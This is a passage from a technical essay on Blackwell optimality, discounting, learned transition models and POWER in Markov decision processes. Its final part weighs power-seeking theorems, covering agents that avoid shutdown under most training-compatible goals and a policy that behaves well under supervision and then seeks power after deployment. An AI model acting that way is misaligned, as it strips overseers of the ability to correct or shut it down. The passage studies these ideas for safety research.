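Small irregularities in the odds have less effect. If an orbit has no ties when the odds are exactly equal, a small enough change in the odds reverses none of its preferences, so the majority stays the same. How small the change has to be depends on the closest near-tie in the orbit.

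### When the agent can't see the state

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the agent can see the state. In *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille study agents that receive only signals about the state and don't see their rewards. They give an example with two states and two actions in which no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

We can picture it as a robot outside a sticking door. Each push gets the robot through with probability 1/2. Once inside, it earns 1 for every step in which it works, but nothing when it pushes. It earns nothing at all while it is outside, and it has no sensors to find out where it is. If it pushes N times and then works forever, its score per step is

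γᴺ(1 − 2⁻ᴺ).

Each push delays the work by a step but halves the chance that the robot is still outside. The best number of pushes is 3 at γ = 0.9, 6 at γ = 0.99 and 9 at γ = 0.999. This number grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single plan is optimal for all γ close to 1.

A slightly weaker kind of optimal strategy does exist. A strategy is Blackwell ε-optimal if its score is within ε of the best possible score at every discount rate above some value. For example, the robot can push seven times and then work. This leaves less than a 1% chance that it is outside, so the plan's score is within 0.01 of the best at all high discount rates. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, actions and signals, such a strategy exists for every ε above 0. Its average reward over n steps is also within ε of the best possible for every large enough n.

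The theorem covers many agents that are unsure of their own reward. If the robot with the smudged label has a finite list of possible reward functions, we can treat the true function as part of the hidden state and a directory in the lobby as a signal.

In the door example, one plan works for every ε. The robot pushes at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and works the rest of the time. It never stops pushing, so the chance that it is still outside tends to zero, but the pushes take up a vanishing share of its time. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether every problem of this kind has such a plan, and whether the robot can always manage with a non-random rule that depends only on its current beliefs. They prove that such a rule is enough, for any fixed ε, if the robot receives no signals.

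### Infinitely many states

The usual way to handle hidden states is to treat the agent's belief as the state. The robot's belief is the probability that it is still outside, which can be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The problem is then fully observed but has infinitely many states, so Blackwell's proof doesn't apply.

If the robot's belief stopped changing after 20 pushes, the problem would again have finitely many belief states, so a Blackwell-optimal policy would exist. But the 20th push is worth making only if the robot's effective horizon exceeds a million steps. So a large finite problem can have a Blackwell-optimal policy that only an extremely patient agent would follow.

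When there are infinitely many states, even an ε-optimal strategy may not exist. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an example by Lehrer and Sorin with countably many states, finitely many actions and no randomness. In this example, the best discounted score as γ approaches 1 and the best average reward over n steps as n grows tend to different limits, so no strategy can be nearly optimal in both senses when ε is small. This failure does not occur when the states are beliefs about a hidden state with finitely many possible values, because any given strategy earns almost the same average reward from two similar beliefs. Rosenberg and colleagues use this property to combine plans for different horizons into one strategy.

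### Choosing from a limited set of policies

A large state space also has far too many policies for an agent to represent. Ayoub and colleagues therefore ask what Blackwell optimality means within a restricted set of policies. They rank policies by average value over a distribution of starting states, since a restricted set may contain no policy that is best from every state. If the set is finite and the task has a fixed maximum length, some policy in the set is best at every sufficiently high discount rate. The argument is the same as for Blackwell's theorem.

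In their setting, the agent receives 1 for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. Let p be a policy's probability of success and L the average number of steps it takes when it succeeds. For γ close to 1, its value is approximately

p·(1 − (1−γ)(L−1)).

A sufficiently patient agent therefore maximises accuracy first and then prefers the policy that succeeds in the fewest steps. Ayoub and colleagues illustrate this with three policies. The first two always succeed, in either 3 or 4 steps, but differ in how often they take 4. The third takes 2 steps but succeeds only with probability p. If the first policy takes 4 steps 20% of the time, the second does so 60% of the time, and p is 0.9, then the third is best when γ is below about 0.915 and the first is best above that.

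Ayoub and colleagues use this result to shorten the reasoning that language models write before they answer. They discount the reward for a correct answer according to the number of reasoning tokens, but leave formatting rewards undiscounted. On GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, they report much shorter responses with the same accuracy as without discounting. Because the responses were shorter, the discounted runs generated more of them in training to keep the total number of tokens comparable.

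They conclude that reasoning can be shortened without reducing accuracy, up to a point that depends on the problem and the set of policies. The theorem supports this only if γ is high enough, and longer responses require a higher γ. Suppose that one policy is right 90% of the time with answers of 1,000 tokens, and another is right 89% of the time with answers of 500. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only if γ⁵⁰⁰ exceeds 89/90, which requires an effective horizon of about 45,000 tokens.

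### Computing POWER in a large environment

The onlooker can estimate POWER with the same simulation she used for optimality probability. Solving the MDP for one reward function gives the optimal value of every state, so she can estimate POWER at every state from one set of sampled reward functions.

For an open grid, we can calculate POWER at both extremes of γ without simulation. If the grid is 100 by 100 squares, the agent can stay or move to an adjacent square, and rewards are independent and uniform, then only the best next square matters as γ approaches 0. Counting the square it is on, the agent can choose from three squares in a corner, four on an edge and five in the interior, so POWER is 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 respectively. As γ approaches 1, every square has the same POWER, 10,000/10,001, because every move is reversible and the agent can reach the best square from anywhere.

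One-way doors create lasting differences in POWER. Suppose an agent can go to a nearby hub with two end states, which has a POWER of 2/3, or enter a one-way corridor that leads to a hub with 100 end states. At γ = 0.9, the corridor's entrance has more POWER than the nearby hub only if there are at most 10 states between the entrance and the end states. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 107. A short-sighted agent can therefore have more POWER in one part of a building and a patient agent in another, even under the same prior.

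### Solving for many rewards at once

Solving a large MDP separately for thousands of reward functions can take too long. Zero-shot reinforcement learning methods do most of their computation before they receive a reward function. This is possible because the reward doesn't affect how often a given policy visits each state.

If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, we can store, for each of several policies, the discounted sum of features that follows each action in each state. The value of a stored policy under new weights w is then the dot product of w and the stored sums. We can also combine the policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored sums are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state, though it may not be optimal.

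Forward-backward representations learn the features as well. They approximate the discounted number of visits to state s′, after action a in state s, by a product

F(s, a, z)·B(s′),

where F and B are lists of m numbers and z is a list of m numbers that selects a policy. The policy for z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z)·z. Given a reward function, we set z to the sum of R(s′)B(s′) over all states, or estimate that sum from a sample. The product F(s, a, z)·z is then the approximate value of each action, so we get a policy without further training. If the approximation were exact for every z, the policy would be optimal.

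But z has only m numbers, so two reward functions that give the same z get the same policy. This compression works well if the rewards we care about differ mainly in a few broad ways, but much less well for an onlooker who treats each state's reward as independent. With 10,000 states and m = 100, z can capture only about 1% of the variation in such a reward function on average. If she used the resulting policies to estimate how often Right is optimal, she would in effect be assuming that the agent's reward depends on 100 features, and her answer would depend on where x lies among them.

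## What changes when the transitions are learned from data?

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. An agent or an observer often has to estimate them by counting what happened after each action. These estimates contain errors, and the same error matters more to a patient agent than to a short-sighted one.

### A leak that the data may miss

Suppose that x in the fork is not quite terminal. At each step the agent spends there, it has a chance of 0.001 of falling into a sink, a terminal state that always pays 0. On the per-step scale we have used for the fork, Left then scores

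(1−γ)/(1−0.999γ) · R(x)

instead of R(x). The table gives this share of R(x), and the probability that Right is optimal when all rewards outside the sink are uniform.

| Discount rate | Share of its value that x keeps | P(Right) without the leak | P(Right) with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.999 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 0.9999 | 9% | 0.67 | 0.997 |

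The agent stays at x for 1,000 steps on average before it falls into the sink. That is far longer than the effective horizon of 10 steps at γ = 0.9, but a tenth of the 10,000-step horizon at γ = 0.9999.

A learner that watches 1,000 steps at x has a 37% chance of seeing no leak (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and will then probably conclude that x is terminal. This mistake is almost harmless at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.9999 it can greatly reduce the agent's reward. For example, if R(x) is 0.9 and the better state behind the hub is worth 0.6, the agent goes Left, expecting 0.9 per step, and gets about 0.08. The learner needs about 3,000 steps at x for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once.

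### How wrong can a value be?

The standard bound on such errors is the simulation lemma, which compares the value of a policy in the true environment with the value of the same policy in the learned model. Let p be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. In the leak example, p is 0.001. If all rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, the lemma limits the error per step to

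γp/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.9999 and p = 0.001 this is about 10, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 1 per step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced it with

γp/(1−γ+γp),

which is 0.91 for the same numbers and never exceeds 1.

Their proof tracks the overlap between the two models' probability distributions over the agent's state. This overlap is at least 1−p after one step and at least (1−p)ᵗ after t steps. Rewards differ by at most 1 per step, so the expected rewards after t steps differ by at most 1−(1−p)ᵗ. Summing these differences with the usual discount weights gives the bound. The older proof adds a new error of p at every step, so its total eventually exceeds 1, the largest possible probability.

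The bound can't be made smaller, because the leak example reaches it exactly when R(x) = 1. Lobel and Parr prove this with the same construction, and point out that a leak works like a lower discount rate. An agent at x with discount rate γ and a leak of p values its stay as it would with no leak and a discount rate of γ(1−p).

The agent loses at most twice the bound in reward by planning in the wrong model, because the model's value estimates may be too high for the policy the agent picks and too low for the one it should have picked. Both bounds hold for every reward function between 0 and 1, since p depends only on the transitions.

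The guarantee is useful only if p is small compared with 1−γ. The error of an estimated probability usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. An agent that relies on this bound alone therefore needs about 100 times as much data when its horizon becomes 10 times as long.

### Planning with a lower discount rate

When data are scarce, an agent can do better by planning as if it were less patient than it is. Take the fork with R(h) = 0.2, R(x) = 0.6, R(y) = 0.9 and R(z) = 0.3, and let the true discount rate be 0.999. Suppose that the leak is at y instead of x, but the data don't show it. An agent that plans with γ = 0.999 goes Right and gets 0.45 per step. An agent that plans with any rate below 4/7 goes Left and gets 0.6. But if y doesn't leak, the second agent gives up 0.3 per step. A lower planning rate therefore helps only if the losses from the model's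 errors about the distant future exceed what the agent would gain by looking that far.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They take the policy that is optimal in the learned model at the planning rate and evaluate it in the true environment at the true rate. They explain the benefit of a lower planning rate as protection against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a small sample. For a fixed reward function, the set of policies that are optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities never loses a member as γ rises. If the reward depends on the action and no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward, the set contains only one policy at γ = 0. For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least |A|ⁿ⁻² of the |A|ⁿ policies, where n is the number of states.

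The set can't shrink because we can always slow an environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.5 in some environment. If we change the environment so that the agent stays in place with probability 8/9 at every step, an agent with γ = 0.9 values every policy at exactly five times its value at γ = 0.5 in the original environment. The ranking is the same, so the policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 in the slower environment.

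This count doesn't help when the reward depends only on the state, as it does in the fork. We can then make any policy optimal at every discount rate by choosing transitions where its actions lead to the best state and all others lead to a worse one. Jiang and colleagues also note that every policy could be optimal at every rate if the reward were free to vary. For such cases, they instead measure how easily the values of policies can fit random noise in the data. They prove a similar bound with this measure, but show only in simulations that the measure grows with γ.

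Their first bound becomes easy to read if we write h for the planning horizon 1/(1−γ) and h* for the true horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in value is at most

h* − h + 2ch²,

where c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples of every action in every state, and grows slowly with the number of possible policies. The first part, h* − h, is the cost of looking less far ahead, and no amount of data reduces it. The last term is the cost of the model's errors. The bound is smallest at h = 1/(4c), so the best planning horizon grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data.

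The bound is a very weak guarantee. With 10 states, 2 actions, a true discount rate of 0.99, 95% confidence and 10,000 samples of each action in each state, the best planning horizon is about 10 steps. At that horizon, the bound limits the agent's loss only to 95 out of a possible 100.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount rate of 0.99. For each one they drew data sets of 5 to 50 short runs with random actions. The best discount rate for planning rose with the amount of data in almost every MDP, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. Choosing the rate by cross-validation, which plans on one part of the data and tests on the rest, came close to the best fixed rate at every sample size. Similarly, the best search depth for a planner that samples possible futures increased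 with the number of samples.

The rates are probably this low partly because of the environments. Each action leads to one of five states randomly chosen from the ten, so its effects fade within a few steps and an agent that ignores the distant future misses little. In the fork, by contrast, the first move decides everything that follows. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the benefit depends on how quickly the process mixes and how evenly the data cover the states.

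A longer planning horizon becomes worthwhile when the learner has better information about the transitions. In the experiments of *POMRL* (2022), the best discount rate for planning rose both when the learner had more samples and when it gave more weight to an accurate prior model of the transitions. The best rate may also differ between states. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a few states can make the Blackwell threshold very high, and suggests adapting the discount rate to each state.

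An agent that plans over a short horizon can miss a large penalty just beyond it. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one action brings small rewards up to the planning horizon and a penalty of M right after it. The short-sighted planner takes that action, and its loss can be arbitrarily large because M can be. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a lower rate doesn't help either when agents have to reach distant goals and the only reward is far away. For such tasks, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) recommends shortening the horizon differently, by having one policy choose intermediate goals and another carry them out. Each policy then has a simpler problem to solve, and the distant reward keeps its weight.

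The agent's first move depends on the discount rate it plans with, whatever its true rate is. For example, with uniform rewards and ten end states behind the hub, an agent with a true rate of 0.99 that plans with γ = 0.5 goes Right with probability 0.70 instead of 0.90. An agent that plans with a lower rate because data is scarce therefore has a weaker tendency to keep its options open.

### Enough data for every reward function

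The onlooker doesn't know the reward function, so she needs a transition model that is good enough for every possible reward function. Reward-free exploration is the study of how to collect data for learning such a model. The agent first explores without any reward for a number of episodes, each H steps long. It then receives a reward function and has to compute a nearly optimal policy from the data it has already collected.

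Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that about

H⁵S²A/ε²

episodes are enough for S states and A actions, up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. With high probability, the agent can then find a policy within ε of the best for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. Their algorithm picks one state at a time, pretends that only this state pays a reward, and learns to visit it as often as possible. States that no policy can reach often stay poorly explored, but they contribute little to the value of any policy.

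Later algorithms need far fewer episodes when H is large. To compare them, we measure ε as a share of the largest total reward that an episode can bring, which turns the H⁵ of Jin and colleagues into H³. On this scale, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists bounds of

SAH²(S + log(1/δ))/ε² and SAH(S + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For episodes of 100 steps, the factor that depends on H falls from a million to 10,000 and then to 100. The bound with H² belongs to Kaufmann and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*. Instead of aiming at one state after another, their algorithm explores wherever the possible error in the value of any policy under any reward function is largest. Ménard and colleagues reached the bound with a single H by giving the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions that shrinks faster as it tries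 them more often.

All these bounds grow with the square of the number of states, because the learner has to estimate a distribution over next states for each action. If the agent only has to be ready for N particular reward functions, a bound of about H³SA·log(N)·log(1/δ)/ε² applies. This suits an onlooker who has drawn 10,000 reward functions for a simulation, since log(10,000) is only about 9. She needs much less data when the environment has many states and short episodes.

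*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies very large environments. It shows that if both the transitions and the rewards are linear in a known list of features, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features and the horizon, but not on the number of states or actions. If only the optimal values are linear in the features, some environments require exponentially many samples.

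The onlooker can still estimate P(Right) closely if the policies she finds are only nearly optimal. Suppose her model gives the per-step scores of Left and Right to within ε for every reward function. She then picks the wrong action only when the true scores are within 2ε of each other. With uniform rewards in the original fork, her estimate of P(Right) is therefore off by at most 2ε. For example, if the scores are accurate to within 0.01, the estimate is accurate to within 0.02.

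### Finding the optimal policy exactly

Learning the Blackwell-optimal policy itself is harder. Denis (2019) ran an early test in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper marked as work in progress. The agent can stay where it is for a small reward or travel to a distant state with a large one. Travelling is optimal above a discount rate of about 0.8472. Denis used delayed Q-learning, which guarantees, with high probability, a policy whose value is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

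At a discount rate less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the threshold, with a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs ended with the agent staying put. This policy isn't even average-optimal, and each run took about 26 billion steps to find it. At a rate of 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, all five runs found the Blackwell-optimal policy, after about 100 billion steps. But the measured difference in value between travelling and staying was only 0.0025 in these runs, much less than the tolerance, so the wrong policy would also have satisfied the guarantee. The results illustrate a general difficulty, which is that just above the threshold a policy can be almost optimal in discounted value and still be the wrong one in the long run. Five runs of one algorithm on one small problem aren't enough to estimate how often learners fail in this way.

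Boone and Tuynman settled in 2025 when a learner can know that it has found the right policy. Their opening example has two states and one unknown number, θ:

- In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 2 or move to state 2 for a reward of 0.
- In state 2, it can stay for a reward of 2 + θ or move to state 1 for a reward of 3.

The agent should settle in state 2 if θ is positive and in state 1 if θ is negative. If θ is 0, both plans earn 2 per step in the long run, but the agent earns more on the way if it settles in state 1. The Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore unique for every value of θ near 0.

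Each observed reward contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the learner can only estimate θ. When θ is 0, the estimate is positive about half the time, however many observations the learner has. A learner that solves the estimated model exactly will therefore recommend the wrong policy about half the time.

Boone and Tuynman avoid the problem with an algorithm called HOPE (Higher Order Policy iteration Epsilonized), which explores by choosing actions at random and solves its estimated model again after every step. HOPE compares policies first by gain, then by bias, and so on up the orders. It treats differences below a tolerance as ties and uses the next order to break them. The tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), so after a million steps it is about 0.03, while the typical error in an estimated reward is about 0.002. Because the error shrinks faster than the tolerance,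 HOPE eventually treats true ties as ties. It also eventually detects true differences, because the tolerance shrinks toward zero. Boone and Tuynman prove that the chance of a wrong recommendation tends to zero at every order, up to and including Blackwell optimality.

Because of the tolerance, if θ is 0.01, HOPE treats the two plans as tied in the long run until about step 100 million, and it recommends the wrong one until then.

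### When can a learner stop?

HOPE eventually recommends the right policy, but the learner can't tell when it has. In the example, a learner at θ = 0 can never rule out a tiny positive θ. Detecting θ = 0.001 with reasonable confidence takes about four million observations, and detecting a θ ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. So the learner can never certify, with a fixed small chance of error, that settling in state 1 is best.

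The general theorem uses a weaker kind of optimality, called Bellman optimality. A policy is Bellman-optimal if, under the policy's own gain and bias, no action in any state leads to a higher gain, and no action that keeps the gain the same has a higher sum of immediate reward and expected bias of the next state. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is Bellman-optimal, but the reverse is false. At θ = 0, settling in state 2 is also Bellman-optimal, because an agent that plans to settle there has the same bias in state 1 whether it leaves at once or stays one step longer, and it gains nothing by leaving state 2.

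Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner whose recommendations become reliable can stop in finite time with a certificate if and only if the environment has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. The condition is the same whether the goal is an average-optimal, a bias-optimal or a Blackwell-optimal policy. This is surprising for average optimality, because settling in either state is average-optimal at θ = 0.

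A second Bellman-optimal policy prevents a certificate. Suppose a learner stops after a finite amount of data. Environments that differ only slightly from the true one would have produced the same data with nearly the same probability, so the certified policy has to be optimal in all of them. But a tiny change to the environment can make either Bellman-optimal policy the only average-optimal one. We first lower the reward of every action that the policy we want to favor doesn't use. Then we add a small chance of a random jump at every step, so that the agent keeps returning to every state, and adjust the rewards to compensate. Now a poor choice in any state lowers the long-run average, even if it used to affect only the rewards collected before the agent settled into its long-run behavior. Applying this change to each of the two policies gives two environments, both as close to the true one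 as we like, with different best policies.

If the true environment has a unique Bellman-optimal policy, that policy is also the unique Bellman-optimal one in every environment within some distance of the true environment. The learner can compute a safe value for this distance, and HOPE stops once its margin of error is smaller than that value. The distance is smaller when the second-best action in some state is nearly as good as the best, or when the agent takes a long time to travel between states. With five states, two actions in each and 95% confidence, reaching a margin of 0.01 takes about 1.1 million trials of every action.

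Random rewards almost always make the Bellman-optimal policy unique. Boone and Tuynman show that a Bellman-optimal policy is unique if every other action is strictly worse by the test above and the policy has only one set of states that it keeps revisiting. When the rewards have a density, an exact tie in this test has probability zero, unless two actions in the same state have the same reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Two buttons that do the same thing would tie, but the second lobby in the fork would not create a tie because it has its own reward.

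Even when uniqueness holds with probability 1, the learner may take a long time to stop. The probability that the smallest advantage is below a small d is typically proportional to d, while the amount of data needed when the smallest advantage is d grows like 1/d². The average amount of data over random reward functions is then infinite, for the same reason that the average required horizon was infinite in the fork.

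A learner can also report a set of policies and keep shrinking it. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) does this for a fixed finite list of policies and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the set contains the optimal ones at all times. Its result on how long the set takes to shrink to one policy again assumes a unique optimal policy.

### Terminal states can't be certified

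All of these results by Boone and Tuynman assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. Without this assumption, a learner might get stuck before it has seen the best part of the environment. In the fork, HOPE would enter x on its first step half the time and never learn anything about y or z. The assumption excludes terminal states, which the agent can never leave, and the shutdown results depend on such a state.

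Letting the learner restart from s₀ would solve the problem of exploration, but not the problem of the leak. Suppose R(x) = 0.9, R(y) = R(z) = 0.6, and x is terminal, so Left is Blackwell-optimal. If x instead had a one-in-a-trillion chance per step of leaking into the sink, the long-run average of Left would be 0 and Right would be Blackwell-optimal. No finite number of visits can rule out such a small leak. A learner can therefore never certify from data alone that Left is Blackwell-optimal, even though Left is far from tied with Right. It has to assume that x is terminal, perhaps because it knows how the environment was built.

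For an agent with a fixed discount rate below 1, the problem is much milder. At γ = 0.99, a leak of one in a trillion changes Left's score by about one part in ten billion. A few thousand visits without a leak are enough to show that x keeps most of its value.

### Planning for the worst transition model

An agent can consider a set of transition models that fit the data, rather than a single estimate, and choose the policy with the best worst-case value. This problem is called a robust MDP. Grand-Clément and Petrik extend Blackwell optimality to robust MDPs in which the possible distributions for each state and action form a polytope, and the worst case can combine any choice of these distributions across states and actions. They prove that a robust Blackwell threshold exists and extend their upper bound to it, which gave the first algorithms for computing robust Blackwell-optimal policies.

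As γ approaches 1, robust planning becomes extremely cautious about small uncertainties. Suppose x's chance of leaking into the sink could be anything from 0 to 0.001, y is certainly terminal, and R(x) = 0.9, R(h) = 0.2, R(y) = 0.1 and R(z) = 0. At γ = 0.999, a robust agent goes Left because x is worth at least 0.45. Above about γ = 0.99988, it goes Right for a guaranteed 0.1 per step, because x is worth less than that in the worst case.

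If both x and y might leak, the worst-case long-run average is 0 for either one, so the very patient agent compares the total reward it expects before falling into the sink. Suppose it has spent 1,000 steps at x and 10,000 at y without seeing a leak. With 95% confidence, the leak probabilities per step are at most about 0.003 at x and 0.0003 at y. The worst-case totals are 0.9/0.003 = 300 for Left and 0.2 + 0.1/0.0003, or about 334, for Right. The agent chooses y, although the reward per step there is only a ninth of that at x, because it has ten times as much data about y.

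### More data can weaken the threshold bounds

A learner might also try to compute a Blackwell-optimal policy for its estimated model by solving it at a discount rate above the known bound on the threshold. That bound grows with M, the common denominator of the transition probabilities. Allamigeon and colleagues point out that such a denominator arises naturally when we estimate probabilities as empirical frequencies. If the learner has tried every action 1,000 times, M can be as large as 1,000. For 10 states and W = 1, the bound on the required horizon is then about 1.8 × 10³⁰ steps, compared with 1.8 × 10¹² for M = 10. M can be even larger when the counts differ. With 999 trials of one action and 1,000 of another, it can be 999,000.

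So the bound gets worse as the estimates improve. The true threshold of the estimated model needn't grow with M, but it can when two policies are nearly tied. Suppose the hub offers no choice and sends the agent to y or z with probability 1/2 each, where R(y) = 1, R(z) = 0.2, R(h) = 0.2 and R(x) = 0.6. Left and Right have the same long-run average, but Left is better at every discount rate above 0 because the hub's reward is low. A learner that has passed through the hub n times estimates the chance of reaching y with a typical error of 1/(2√n). If the estimate is too low, Left is better in the estimated model too, but if it is too high by that amount, Right becomes better once the horizon exceeds about √n steps, which is 32 steps for n = 1,000 and 1,000 steps for n = 1,000,000.

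The estimated threshold therefore jumps between 0 and a value that approaches 1, even though the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones. A learner that always plans with a discount rate above the estimated threshold picks Right for about half of all data sets, although Right is wrong at every discount rate in the true environment.

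## Do these results predict what trained agents will do?

In many environments, most rearrangements of any reward function favour the action that keeps more options open. This result supports a prediction about a trained agent only if two assumptions hold. First, the agent's goal must be about as likely to be one rearrangement as another. Second, the agent must pursue that goal in the way the model assumes, even in situations that its training didn't cover. Inferring a danger to humanity also requires assuming that the agent can keep its options open only in ways that harm people.

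### Nobody picks a reward function at random

Thorstad objects to treating the arrangements as equally likely, because an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or he can rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and helping comes out best in only 6 of them. He would therefore commit a crime under three quarters of the arrangements. But his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, so this fraction is almost no evidence of what he will do. Adding more possible crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him more likely to commit one.

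The number of options matters little if designers usually succeed in giving the agent the intended goal. Under its intended goal, the delivery robot accepts being switched off. If training produces that goal 99% of the time and a random member of the orbit otherwise, the probability that the robot avoids shutdown is at most 1%, however many other places it could stay in. That probability depends mainly on how often training fails, which the theorems don't cover.

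The best reply is that we may not know how often training fails. Tarsney sets out this premise as part of the argument for catastrophic risk. If agents with most goals would pursue something by default, it is at least hard to be very confident, before the first deployment, that training has removed the tendency. He doesn't defend the premise himself, and he finds it unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be hard, but he writes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agents would be more than enough to worry about. If the premise is true, it is a good reason for caution, but the count then serves only to identify a tendency to check for, and the probability that trained agents have that tendency has to be estimated from other evidence.

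Training failures also depend on the specific reward and are not random draws. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. To predict this, we would have to study the flaw in that reward, because counting rearrangements would not reveal it.

Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), considers whether people could easily train AI systems not to seek power. Evolution often selected humans for seeking power, and no one was trying to prevent this, whereas AI designers can try. He still expects, by default, to see incentives for power-seeking in the behaviour of systems that plan with strategic awareness and have problematic objectives.

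*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could reinforce misaligned goals. A policy with such goals might predict that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour, so it behaves well and earns high reward, which reinforces the goals behind that behaviour. After training, once it detects that its circumstances have changed, it could seek power more directly. If this can happen, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals. But the argument assumes that the policy already has far-reaching misaligned goals, and we can't work out how probable that is by counting reward functions.

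### Reward need not become the agent's goal

In a footnote they added to their paper, Turner and colleagues write, "This paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals." They consider the assumption roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and false in others. The footnote refers to Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, where he argued that reward changes a network during training, but that the finished network need not try to obtain reward.

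Policy gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, show the difference. They adjust the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Suppose a single number z sets the robot's probability p of going Right, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and that the robot always picks the better office from the hub. The average push on z is then proportional to

p(1−p) · (score of Right − score of Left).

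In our first numerical example at γ = 0.9, the scores differ by 0.23. The push is about 0.058 if the robot tries both actions equally often, and 0.0023 if it goes Right 1% of the time. If it goes Right once in a million attempts, the push is 250,000 times weaker than when it tries both equally often. The reward determines the direction of the change, but its size depends strongly on how often the robot already goes Right. If training stops early, the robot may still go Left although Right is optimal.

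A policy that is optimal throughout training can also fail to pursue the reward elsewhere. If the post room is always on the left during training, a robot that learns to go left earns as much reward as one that learns to go to the post room. In a building with the post room on the right, only the second robot still earns the reward. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a view in which reward functions supply updates that designers use to control how a network generalises.

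Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and says the 2021 paper strongly encourages readers to mistake reward for the agent's target. He is still proud of the paper and thinks it was well written within its scope. He prefers his later work with Tadepalli, which replaces optimality with retargetability, because he thinks it might apply to realistic agents. In an old forum debate, a critic had told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. Turner later added a note conceding the point, but he maintained that the theorems are interesting for understanding agents that plan with an internal utility function.

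That last remark is the strongest reply to his own objection. If a trained system makes plans to achieve a goal, we can apply the theorems to that goal, whatever reward produced it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also covers some processes in which an agent learns from its environment. The reply doesn't apply to a system that has only learned habits, because it has no goal to which we can apply the theorems. For a system that has a goal, we still need to know which goals training tends to produce.

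### Counting only the goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar accept that training shapes the agent's goal, and ask which goals are still possible after training. They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. They call a reward function training-compatible if the trained agent's action in every training state is optimal under it. They assume that the agent learns one of these reward functions as its goal, and that each is equally likely.

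They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both training-compatible. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

For their theorem, Krakovna and Kramar place the agent in a new state where it can choose to shut down. From there it can't reach any state it visited in training, and the shutdown state is also new to it. The training data therefore don't constrain the rewards that matter for this choice, so rearranging those rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another.

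Krakovna and Kramar take a goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting. They count the reward for shutdown only once, but the other state's reward on every visit. If the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to that state, then after the swap it does better by going there than by shutting down. Each of n such states gives a different swap, so at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

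In the fork, suppose x is the shutdown state and gives its reward only once. If we count from the first step after the choice, the agent can make γ/(1−γ) discounted visits to either y or z, which is more than 1 if γ is above 1/2. Right is then better under at least two thirds of the goals. If the agent has to pass through ten states before it reaches y or z, the same result requires γ above about 0.84. As γ rises, the agent can make more than one discounted visit to more distant states, which is why Krakovna and Kramar find that more patient agents avoid shutdown under a larger share of goals.

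This result is stronger for discounted agents than the one for the original fork, where x gave a reward at every step and the delay at the hub broke the symmetry. But when shutdown ends the rewards, the result depends on their sign. At γ = 0.9, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Right is optimal with probability 99.9%. With rewards between −1 and 0, that probability falls to about 4%, because staying active means receiving penalties forever. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, which rules out designs that give the robot a small penalty at every step to make it hurry.

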